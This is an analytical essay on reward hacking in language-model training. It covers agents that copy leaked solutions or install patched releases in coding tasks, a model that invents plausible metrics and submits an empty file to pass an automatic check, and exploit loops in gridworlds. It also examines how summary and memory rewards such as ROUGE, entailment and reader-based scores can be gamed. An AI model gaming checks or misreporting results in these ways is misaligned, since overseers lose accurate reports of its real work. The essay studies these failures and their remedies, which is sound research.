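A long task may give an agent no reward for thousands of attempts, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. The best-known example of this approach failing is a boat-racing agent that OpenAI described in 2016. The researchers wanted it to finish a race in the video game CoastRunners, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

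The gridworlds include a simplified boat race, in which the agent earns reward for entering arrow squares in the right direction and the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini often stepped onto one arrow, stepped back and repeated this. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit loop, but it is a weak example of gaming because GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of only 9.43, compared with 24.07 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. GPT-5-mini may have been stuck, whereas the CoastRunners agent had found a way to score more than it would by racing.

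Çağatan and Zhao also checked whether models failed because nobody had told them the goal. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told. They conclude that the missing instruction was not the main problem. But adding it closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so its absence explains a good deal of the poor performance.

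### An answer left within reach

Coding tasks are useful for reinforcement learning because a computer can run tests on the result. They are also prone to leaking the solution, since designers often build them from real software projects where somebody has already written it.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 27 billion parameters on coding, terminal and office tasks. In one set of tasks, CodeWorld, the agent must implement a feature across several files from a written specification. The reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise. In some attempts, the agent found an existing implementation elsewhere in its environment and copied it. During one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward.

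Given these two figures, at most 29% of attempts earned a reward. Only 57.16% of the rewarded attempts were honest, so the apparent success rate was about 1.75 times the honest success rate. A team that watched only the reward would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to write software.

Such a leak can strongly affect training because Zhang and colleagues compare each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other seven attempts at the same task. If one attempt copies the answer and passes while seven honest attempts fail, the copy has an advantage of +1 and each honest failure has an advantage of −1/7, so the update reinforces only copying. Groups with few honest successes were probably common, since a model used for initial screening had failed all eight attempts at 83% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files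 from changes.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in repair tasks, where an agent receives an old version of a project and a description of a bug. The agent is supposed to work out a repair, and its reward depends on tests. In one case the agent instead installed a newer release of the project and read the corrected source code. In others it downloaded the current code or looked up the original discussion of the bug.

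Whether looking up a published fix counts as gaming depends on the intended skill. A maintainer who only wants a working program may be happy with such a fix. But Xiaomi wanted to train the model to derive repairs, and a model that learns to look them up may be unable to repair a bug that nobody has fixed.

Xiaomi cut off network access, removed traces of the solutions and had another agent search the environments for remaining leaks. That agent repeatedly found routes the developers had missed, so they continued until it found no more. During training, a grader model examined attempts and set the reward to zero when it could confirm a copied answer. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts in the final runs. With about 25,000 attempts per update, this could still mean several hundred cases per update, not counting any the grader missed.

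### Surface features that raise the score

Some shortcuts exploit a scorer's bias towards features that often accompany good work, and these require no leak or faulty software. Wang and colleagues list length, polite or deferential wording, agreement with the user and attractive formatting as common examples in models trained on human preferences. The designers want a helpful answer, but the reward reflects what people tend to prefer or what a learned model tends to score highly, so the policy produces more of whatever raises the reward. Scorers of summaries can have similar weaknesses.

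Software tests can also reward workarounds. Xiaomi compared training with and without a grader that examined the quality of passing patches. In separate audits of policies trained without the grader, Xiaomi found a growing number of speculative workarounds, such as code that hides errors or relaxes input checks. These made the patches more likely to pass the tests but made the programs harder to maintain. Policies trained with the grader tended to write smaller, more precise patches. Xiaomi gives no figures for these audits, so the size of the difference is unclear.

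An answer key checks only the final answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied how models reached their answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They define a shortcut as a correct answer that depends on guessing, numerical search or similar methods at the step the problem was meant to test. A panel of judge models flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% to Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. The panel didn't know which answers were correct, so these shares include some solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers, GPT-4.1 had the highest flagged share, 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the lowest, 8.2%.

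Ren and colleagues also instructed three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from flagged solutions. The rest came from unflagged solutions, as the instruction also led models to give up on some problems they could have solved.

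A shortcut can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate method. One problem in the study asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the sixth root, searched for primes nearby and found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves that the answer is correct, even though the model may have avoided the intended derivation.

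### The scoring process

In the remaining kind of shortcut, the agent exploits how a score is calculated or checked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models for shortcuts on tasks such as data processing and log analysis. One task asked an agent to prepare data, train a small model and report its performance. An automatic check required the report to contain three numbers and a model file to exist. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero passed the check by inventing plausible numbers and submitting an empty file. A separate evaluation on hidden data exposed the failure.

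In some incidents, agents have gone further and interfered with the scoring system itself.

A scoring process can also reward bad behaviour that brings the agent no benefit. In the office tasks of MACO-RL, where a judge model contributed to the reward, one attempt received the full reward of 1.0 even though the software had rejected 90 malformed tool calls in 144 turns. Two training steps later, all 256 office attempts used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward then collapsed. Zhang and colleagues treat this separately from reward hacking. The distinction is reasonable because the malformed calls didn't help the agent earn its score, although the judge's lenient scoring let training reinforce them along with the rest of the attempt.

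Their first two fixes, subtracting 0.1 for each format error and later shortening the attempts, only delayed the problem. Training became stable after they also ended each attempt at its first malformed call and gave it zero reward.

### Learned in training, shown at test time, or an honest error

A model can take a shortcut because the current training run rewarded doing so, or because it learned the habit in earlier training. An ordinary mistake can also look like a shortcut. These explanations call for different remedies, and a single example often fits more than one.

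The clearest evidence that training has taught a shortcut is a rise in the shortcut's frequency during training, or a difference in its frequency between runs with different rewards. Xiaomi's audits offer some evidence of both kinds, since the workarounds increased when the extra grader was absent. The copying in MACO-RL appeared in training attempts and earned rewards, so updates would have reinforced it. But Zhang and colleagues report its frequency for only one run and not how it changed, so it is unclear how much the model already copied before training.

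Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the gridworlds. The observed reward rose, while the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, arguing that a model that can already earn some reward settles into its current strategy before it tries a better one. Changing the prompts, the credit assignment method and the incentive for varied behaviour did not solve the problem. This is good evidence that the training favoured the wrong behaviour in these small environments, but weaker evidence about large models in realistic tasks.

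Ren and colleagues and Thaman, by contrast, tested finished models rather than training them. Such tests can show how readily a model takes a shortcut, but not which earlier reward, if any, taught it to do so. Thaman addresses this by comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example responses, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman's benchmark also includes harder versions of each task, which take more work to solve honestly but offer the same shortcuts.

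| Model | Shortcut rate, standard tasks | Shortcut rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Thaman regards the large difference between the two DeepSeek models as strong evidence of an association with reinforcement learning. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because R1-Zero also lacks V3's training on example responses, which may have discouraged shortcuts. An experiment that added reinforcement learning to V3 and changed nothing else would be more informative. Thaman finds a difference in the same direction among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but those models differ in even more ways.

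The samples are also small. Thaman's confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored observations per model, so a rate below 1% depends on one or two cases. The breakdown by task type is harder to interpret, because it gives DeepSeek-V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% on each of four types, while a single case among roughly 70 observations would be 1.4%. The overall difference between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero is much too large to result from small samples, but the breakdown adds little evidence of it.

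All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder tasks, where successful honest runs needed a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. This supports the idea that models are more inclined to take shortcuts when honest work requires more steps. A model that takes no shortcuts in an easy test may therefore still take them in harder work.

Honest error is easiest to recognise when the agent gains nothing from it. Another gridworld measures whether an agent avoids resisting an interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high hidden score of 41.27, but its written reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption square because it mistook the square for an item to collect. The score looks like safe behaviour but came from a misunderstanding, which in another environment could as easily produce something that resembles gaming.

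Written reasoning can sometimes show whether a model took a shortcut deliberately or by mistake. In Thaman's study, 72% of shortcut cases from models with visible reasoning included an explicit justification, usually an appeal to efficiency or lack of time. In these cases the model had noticed the shortcut and chosen it, though it did not necessarily regard the choice as cheating. The other 28% are harder to classify, because a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced it.

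### Missing base rates

Krakovna's list shows that many kinds of specification gaming are possible, and it can help designers think of tests. It cannot show how common each kind is, because people submit surprising or amusing cases and not the thousands of training runs in which nothing interesting happened. A list with ten simulator faults and two misleading sensors would not mean that simulator faults are five times as common, since they may just be easier to notice and more fun to describe.

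The 2026 studies do better because they count attempts, but their percentages are not comparable. The 12.33% in MACO-RL is a share of training attempts on one set of tasks before repairs. Xiaomi's figure of under 2% covers confirmed cases after extensive repairs. Thaman counts scored steps and chains of steps, and Ren and colleagues count solutions to problems that include some of the hardest available. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a newly trained memory writer would game its reward.

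The rates also depend on the detector. Thaman inspected 50 runs that the automatic rules had not flagged and found no shortcuts. If nearly 6% of unflagged runs did contain shortcuts, a sample of 50 would still show none about one time in twenty. Eight of the 13 models have measured rates below 6% on the standard tasks, so the inspection is reassuring about the models with high rates but is little help in judging the differences among those near zero.

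Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because their judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts identified. But the judges also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered legitimate. If both error rates applied everywhere, the judges would overcount shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%. The very low rate on easy problems suggests that false alarms are rarer there, so the error rates probably vary between problems. The increase in shortcuts from easy to difficult problems is more reliable than any single percentage.

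Shortcuts are likely to be even harder to detect in summaries and memories. A boat circling in a lagoon is obviously not racing, and a copied program may match its source line by line, but a memory that omits the auditor's reasons can still look like competent notes.

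## Summaries scored by word overlap, entailment or a learned judge

A designer can reward a summarisation model by scoring the text of its summaries, without having anyone use them. The scorer may compare a summary with one that a person wrote, check it against the source, or estimate how people would rate it. Each method gives high scores to some texts that are much easier to produce than a good summary.

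### Word overlap

ROUGE is a family of formulas that compare a summary with a reference, meaning a summary that a person wrote for the same document. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. With m matches, s words or pairs in the summary and r in the reference, the precision is m/s and the recall is m/r. The usual score is their harmonic mean:

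F = 2m / (s + r)

Suppose that the reference for an auditors' report is "The auditors objected because the company counted unsigned contracts as revenue", which has 11 words.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue included deals that customers had not signed, and the auditors complained. | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| The auditors objected. Because the company. Counted contracts as. The. | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

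The garbled summary has ten words, and nine of them match the reference in the right order, so its ROUGE-L score is 2 · 9 / (10 + 11) = 0.86. The readable summary shares only "revenue", "the" and "auditors" with the reference, but it explains the objection. The garbled summary lacks both "unsigned" and "revenue".

A fluent summary can also score well while reversing the facts. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives a radiology example in which the reference begins "pneumothorax is seen" (a collapsed lung). A summary that begins "no pneumothorax is observed" scores 0.77 on ROUGE-L, while a correct but wordier one scores 0.44. Applying the formula above to the printed words gives 0.80 and 0.63, so the size of the gap may depend on details of the calculation, but the false summary scores higher in both cases.

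Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found that training on ROUGE can produce garbled text. They trained a recurrent neural network, a design older than today's large language models, on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One version learned by imitation, predicting each next word of the reference summary. A second started from the first and continued with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the only reward. A third combined the two objectives. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, or how well it captured the important parts of the article.

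| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE-L score had the worst human ratings for both readability and relevance. Its most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences towards the end of a summary. One summary, about a Formula One race, contained "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." and scored 50.00 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, while the combined model's more readable summary scored 44.00. A fragment can raise the score by adding matching words, and ROUGE has no penalty for unfinished sentences.

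Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

Adding the imitation objective solved the readability problem, because imitation penalises improbable strings of words. Jiang and Bansal (2018) adopted the same mixture for this reason in *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*. Models trained on the mixture can still write false summaries. The combined model's summary of the Formula One article refers to "the 11 races in Bahrain", although the article describes 11 races since a collision in Belgium.

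The reference summary can be a poor target. Stiennon and colleagues found that in 20 of 143 cases, their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article to the reference by a wide margin. In 13 of the 20, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information absent from the article. Training on ROUGE would reward a model for reproducing these faults.

### Rewards learned from human ratings

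ROUGE became popular partly because it can rank summarisation systems reliably when researchers average its scores over many documents. Reinforcement learning uses the score of each summary separately, so the errors don't average out. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured how serious this problem is. They used existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles, on a scale from −1 to 1. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two for its article.

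Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L rated as good met this standard, and ROUGE-L gave good ratings to only 43% of those that did. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best of the 12 formulas that Böhm and colleagues tested reached only 0.33. A summarisation model trained on such a score will often learn from the wrong summary.

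Böhm and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on the human ratings. It scores a summary using only the article, with no reference summary. Its scores agreed with the ratings significantly better than ROUGE did, and people rated summaries from models trained on it higher than summaries from models trained on ROUGE. But the agreement was measured on summaries that had not been optimised against the new reward, so it cannot show whether the scores would still match human ratings under heavy optimisation.

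Stiennon and colleagues tested this directly with human labellers. Their dataset contained 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and they trained policies of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters against reward models of the same size. After moderate optimisation, the smaller policy produced summaries that labellers preferred to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation.

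The over-optimisation experiment used a series of policies trained against an earlier version of the reward model, with different KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. As the penalty weakened, the reward continued to rise, but the labellers' preference fell further below the prediction. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

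Stiennon and colleagues published samples from an over-optimised policy with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. By their formula, choosing the best of 2,048 samples gives a divergence of only about 6.6. They describe the policy's summaries as "clearly long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies", but found that they still reflected the rough gist of the posts, so a quick check that a summary is on topic would have missed the problem.

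This experiment is stronger evidence than the later work of Gao and colleagues in one respect, because its true preferences came from people instead of a larger reward model. But it tested only one early reward model, and the final version might have withstood more optimisation.

Tests on artificial summaries suggest some shortcuts a policy could take. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher in 65.7% of cases, probably because many posts elsewhere on Reddit end with such a question. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so in only 25.5%. But the larger model did worse on repetition. It scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in 41.6% of cases, compared with 15.4% for the smaller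 model.

Both models were much better at detecting changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time. ROUGE would often miss this error because the words stay nearly the same. Both models also scored longer summaries higher, so part of the policies' advantage came from length.

Agreement between scorers and labellers also depended on who wrote the summaries. The figures below show how often each scorer chose the same summary as a labeller from a pair produced by one source.

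| Source of the summaries | Another labeller | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Imitation, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

On summaries from the policy trained on human feedback, ROUGE agreed with labellers no more often than chance. The reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, but agreement between labellers fell by about the same amount, most likely because this policy's summaries were more alike in quality and harder to rank. The reward model's drop is therefore not clear evidence of gaming, and the anti-correlation under heavy optimisation is much stronger evidence.

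### Entailment

A source text entails a summary if everything in the summary follows from the source. An entailment classifier estimates the probability of this, and designers can use the estimate as a reward. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used an early version of this reward that compared the summary with a reference summary instead of the source. They found that the entailment reward worked better combined with ROUGE than alone, but their automatic measures included ROUGE, which favours the combination.

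Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, compared the summary with the source and used no reference at all. Their reward for a summary y of a source x is

R(x, y) = (1 − α) · log P(x entails y) − α · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where the classifier supplies P and the second term is the usual KL penalty, with weight α. Their main dataset consisted of BBC news articles, with each article's opening sentence removed and used as the reference. Human raters judged that only 23.6% of a sample of these references were fully supported by the rest of the article, so a reward for matching them would often favour unsupported claims.

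The entailment reward also favours summaries that say less, because every extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Suppose the classifier gives each claim a 95% probability of being entailed and treats the claims as independent. A summary with one claim then earns log 0.95 = −0.05, and one with five claims earns −0.26. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would make one very safe statement, such as "The auditors wrote a report". Copying a sentence from the source would be just as safe.

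Roit and colleagues measured both risks. They trained a summarisation model with 11 billion parameters under a weaker penalty (α = 0.1) and a stronger one (α = 0.2). The two versions also differed in how randomly they sampled words. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per model on whether the source supported it and on salience, or whether it captured what was important.

| Writer | Classifier finds it supported | People find it supported | People find it salient | Words also in the source | Length in tokens |
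|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| Entailment, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 72.1% | 20.1 |
| Entailment, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, summaries became 18% shorter and used somewhat more words from the source. A measure of the average length of copied stretches rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, so the model was not copying long passages. Human ratings of support rose by 29 points, almost as much as the classifier's score, which rose by 31, and ratings of salience also improved. Most of the gain in reward under this penalty therefore reflected a real improvement.

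The classifier still accepted far more summaries than the raters did. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters considered unsupported and found that 28 contained a small invented detail, usually a name, number, place or role. For example, one summary called a man the Irish ambassador when the article gave only his name. He had been an ambassador, and the classifier may have accepted the detail because it had learned the fact elsewhere. Training on this reward cannot remove errors that the classifier doesn't detect.

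A smaller model, with 220 million parameters and the same settings as the larger ones, did game the reward. Its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references while the entailment score rose. The average summary length changed only slightly for the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models can more easily satisfy both the reward and the KL penalty. They also suggest that a larger starting model may assign lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, which makes the penalty more effective against them.

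They also studied how individual summaries changed during training. In 60 cases where the classifier's verdict had changed, usually from unsupported to supported, 27 summaries had lost a detail and 13 had replaced one with a broader description. One summary went from saying that two people were arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" to saying only that they were arrested. Removing a detail corrects the summary if the article doesn't support it but loses information if the article does, and the counts don't separate these cases. The higher salience ratings suggest that the omissions did little harm in one-sentence news summaries, but omissions are riskier in a memory used to answer later questions.

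Another entailment scorer rewarded copying. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, considered an entailment metric for multi-document summaries. It sometimes scored the human-written references below summaries from an untrained model. They found that some of the model's summaries closely followed the first paragraph of one source. Such a summary is well supported but doesn't draw on the other documents.

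### Extracted facts

Another approach is to turn both the summary and the reference into a list of facts and compare the lists. Zhang and colleagues did this for chest X-ray reports, using a rule-based program that determines whether a text reports conditions such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Their factual accuracy score is

s = (number of conditions on which the two texts agree) / (number of conditions checked)

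This score would catch the false summary about the collapsed lung, but it also gives credit for every condition that both texts leave out. If a patient has two of ten conditions, a summary that reports no abnormality scores 0.8. Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem and tested their writers with a different measure, factual F1. It calculates precision and recall for each condition over the whole test set and averages the results. On this measure, a writer that never reports pneumonia scores zero for pneumonia, however rare the disease is.

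They trained summarisation models with the accuracy score, ROUGE-L or both as the reward. Every version also kept an imitation objective. The results below are for about 19,000 test reports from Stanford's hospital.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 46.6 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 49.5 | 63.2 |
| Factual accuracy | 48.0 | 65.9 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 |

There was no sign that training led the models to ignore abnormalities. Training on both rewards reduced the use of the stock phrase "no significant interval change", which appeared in 34% of summaries from the imitation-trained model, 24% of those from the model trained on both rewards, and 17% of those by radiologists.

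More surprisingly, the ROUGE-L reward alone achieved about three quarters of the gain in factual F1. The imitation objective is probably one reason this result differs from the damage that Paulus and colleagues found, and the subject matter may be another. Radiologists' summaries are short and use a limited vocabulary, so it is hard to match their wording without reporting the same conditions. How easily a model can game ROUGE therefore depends on the kind of text as well as the formula.

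Two radiologists compared the model trained with both rewards to the imitation model on 50 reports. For overall quality, they preferred the model trained with rewards in 48% of comparisons and the imitation model in 28%, with ties in the rest. For correctness, the figures were 31% and 14%. For fluency, they preferred the model trained with rewards in only 7% of comparisons and the imitation model in 33%. The rewards made the summaries more accurate but less fluent, even though training still included the imitation objective.

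A fact list can also miss errors within a fact. If a summary describes a large collection of fluid as small, the program still records that fluid is present. Zhang and colleagues list wrong adjectives among the errors their method does not cover. They also note that the method would be hard to extend to open-ended subjects, where nobody can list all the relevant facts in advance.

### Topics, judges and rubrics

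Language models make it possible to score summaries on open-ended subjects without such a list. Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to extract topic phrases from each source document and from the summary, and a second model to measure how similar the phrases were in meaning. Coverage is the average similarity between each source topic and its closest match in the summary. Precision is the average in the other direction. The topic reward is

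2 · coverage · precision / (coverage + precision)

averaged over the source documents. They added a reward for keeping close to a target length and trained a writer with half a billion parameters.

A model could easily earn the topic reward with a bare list of topic words. Two of the researchers checked for this by reading 200 randomly chosen summaries from their trained models and found no excessive repetition of topic words. If they recognised every case, finding none in 200 makes a rate above 1.5% unlikely. The researchers think the length reward helped by training the models to stop. Long, repetitive passages also appeared in under 0.2% of these models' summaries, compared with over 3% for models trained by imitation.

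This is good evidence against one obvious shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the summaries contained the right information about each topic. A sentence that mentions an auditors' objection but omits the reason could match the topic "auditors' objection" perfectly. On a dataset of scientific papers, Li and colleagues also drew eight summaries from the trained writer and kept the one with the highest topic score. Its ROUGE-1 score was 30.94, compared with 30.45 without selection, and its similarity in meaning to the reference also rose slightly. It is somewhat reassuring that, by these measures, optimising further for topics still helped a little.

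For comparison, they trained the same small model on a general-purpose reward model that predicts human preferences. On news articles, its ROUGE-1 score rose from 27.22 to 33.07, but the trained model scored below the untrained one on five of eight measures, including both measures of similarity in meaning. This could be gaming, or the reward model may have been unsuited to summaries of several documents. It is hard to tell which without the reward scores or human ratings of these summaries.

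A judge can evaluate a summary more broadly than a topic matcher. The designer may ask a language model for an overall grade, a choice between two summaries, or a verdict on each item of a rubric (a written list of criteria). With a rubric, the reward can be the share of criteria met. If one criterion for the auditors' report is "gives the reason for the objection", a writer could try "The auditors objected on accounting grounds". Whether this earns the point depends on how strict the judge is. A rubric makes an omission easier to detect only if whoever wrote it thought to include a criterion that covers it.

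Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge to test their writers, and they suggest using a judge's verdict as a training reward in future work. Such a reward could be biased towards the summary shown first, as GPT-4.1 was in their tests. They compared pairs of writers on 100 examples, then repeated each comparison with the summaries in the opposite order. In all eight pairings, a writer won more votes when its summaries came first, by 3 to 18 votes per hundred. The topic-trained writer still beat the imitation writer in both orders, so this bias did not decide that comparison.

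Randomising the order during training would turn the position effect into noise that a writer could not exploit. A preference for something in the summary itself, such as a confident tone, would be more dangerous because the writer could learn to supply it. A lenient judge can also reinforce bad behaviour, as in MACO-RL's office tasks, but those were agent tasks and do not show how often a judge would make a similar mistake with summaries.

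### What the scorers share

Each scorer checks for a property that good summaries usually have, such as shared wording, support in the source or appeal to a rater, but bad summaries can have it too. For the auditors' report, the summary "The auditors objected" has a ROUGE-L score of 2 · 3 / (3 + 11) = 0.43, compared with 0.17 for the readable summary that gives the reason. The report also entails the shorter summary, and a program that records whether the auditors objected would mark it correct. Adding an entailment reward and a fact check to ROUGE-L would therefore not be enough to give the better summary a higher score.

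Combining scorers can still remove some shortcuts. An imitation objective discourages broken sentences, and a topic score penalises a summary copied from the first paragraph of one document. But a combination works only if at least one part detects the fault. To detect the missing reason, the designer could test whether someone who has only the summary can say why the auditors objected.

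## Memories scored by whether a reader can answer questions

A designer can turn that test into a training reward. The writer produces a summary or memory m, a reader answers K questions from m without seeing the source, and a scoring function compares the answers with a key:

R(m) = (1/K) · Σₖ s(reader(qₖ, m), aₖ)

Here qₖ is a question, aₖ the correct answer and s a score for how well the reader's answer matches aₖ. The simplest s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Some projects give partial credit for shared words or use a judge model to assign the score.

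When the reader is asked why the auditors objected, the summary "The auditors objected" earns 0, and the one that mentions deals customers had not signed earns 1. ROUGE-L ranked them in the opposite order. But the new reward ranks them correctly only if the reader is asked for the reason and has to find it in the summary.

### From fill-in-the-blank questions to memory agents

Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, trained a model that builds a summary by selecting words and short phrases from an article. They made questions by blanking out a name or a grammatically central word in each sentence of human-written abstracts. A neural network then predicted the missing words from the selected text. The reward combined the network's success with scores for adequacy, fluency and length.

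Fill-in-the-blank questions are easy to produce, but their wording can reveal the answer. For the auditors' report, one question might be "The ____ objected because the company counted unsigned contracts as revenue". A reader could fill in "auditors" without seeing any summary.

The memory agents of 2025 and 2026 apply the same idea to notes. MemAgent (Yu and colleagues) rewards only a correct final answer. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the writer search earlier versions of its memory and adds small rewards at each step. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores the memory as a graph of entities and relations, and rewards retrieving supporting passages as well as answering correctly. In all three projects the writer sees the question while it works, whereas Mem-α withholds the questions until the memory is finished.

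The SAGE paper also includes a simple guarantee for rewards of this kind. If the reader-based score is never more than ε away from the memory's true usefulness, then

true gain ≥ Δ − 2ε

where Δ is the gain in reward. The error counts twice because the score may be too low before training and too high afterwards. With Δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.03, the memory has improved by at least 0.04. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee is worthless. The limit must also hold for the memories that training discovers, not just for those the designer sampled beforehand. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single useless memory that earns full marks makes ε equal to 1.

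### Answers the reader already has

A reader may answer a question from its own training or from text outside the memory, as Tang and colleagues' reader often did with the current chunk. This inflates the reported score but doesn't necessarily distort the writer's training. Suppose the reader in the running example can answer four of the ten questions without the memory. Every memory in a GRPO group then receives the same 0.4 for those questions, which raises the group's mean by 0.4 and leaves the advantages unchanged.

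The writer can learn to earn reward for facts it never stored by prompting the reader to recall them. For example, a memory that names a famous company might help the reader recall who audits it. A reader without that knowledge would fail to answer from the same memory. The reward makes this shortcut possible, but none of these projects reports a writer that learned it.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, use a reward that subtracts what the reader could do without the memory. For a question q with an answer a of n tokens, the information gain is

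gain = (1/n) · [log P(a | q, m) − log P(a | q, no memory)]

If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.2 without the memory and 0.8 with it, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability is 0.8 both with and without the memory, the gain is zero.

Han and colleagues apply this reward only to attempts that end in a correct answer. They take each attempt's gain, subtract the mean gain of the successful attempts in the group, divide by the standard deviation, multiply by 0.2 and add the result to the usual reward of 1. The no-memory term is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels when they subtract the mean. It affects training only when a group contains a single success, because they then use the raw gain. Including the no-memory term therefore makes the gain easier to interpret but has little effect on which memories training reinforces.

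The gain measures support well on fixed texts. Han and colleagues gave their 1.5-billion-parameter model a passage that supported an answer and two copies in which another model had altered the crucial facts. When they ranked the three by gain, the true passage had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.977, where 1 means it always came first. Ranking by the best alternative score, which was based on the model's attention to the passage, gave 0.792. This test doesn't show how the gain behaves once a writer optimises against it.

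### A guess in place of evidence

Suppose the designer shows the writer the ten questions before it starts reading, and one of them is whether the auditors approved the accounts. The writer can guess and put "The auditors did not approve the accounts" in its memory without finding the passage, and the reader will repeat it. If the guess is right, the writer gets the same reward as it would for reading carefully.

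Guessing can be more reliable than preserving a fact through many revisions. In the earlier example, a fact that had to survive 39 revisions reached the reader only 45% of the time, while a guess at the answer to a yes-or-no question, added at the last revision, is right about half the time. Guessing becomes more attractive as questions become more predictable.

Ren and colleagues make a related conjecture about models that solve science problems. They argue that when the reward depends only on the final answer, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and an answer found by search earns the same reward as one that was derived. They don't claim to have shown that this causes the shortcuts in their study. Guessed answers from memory writers are likewise a prediction based on the reward, not a reported result.

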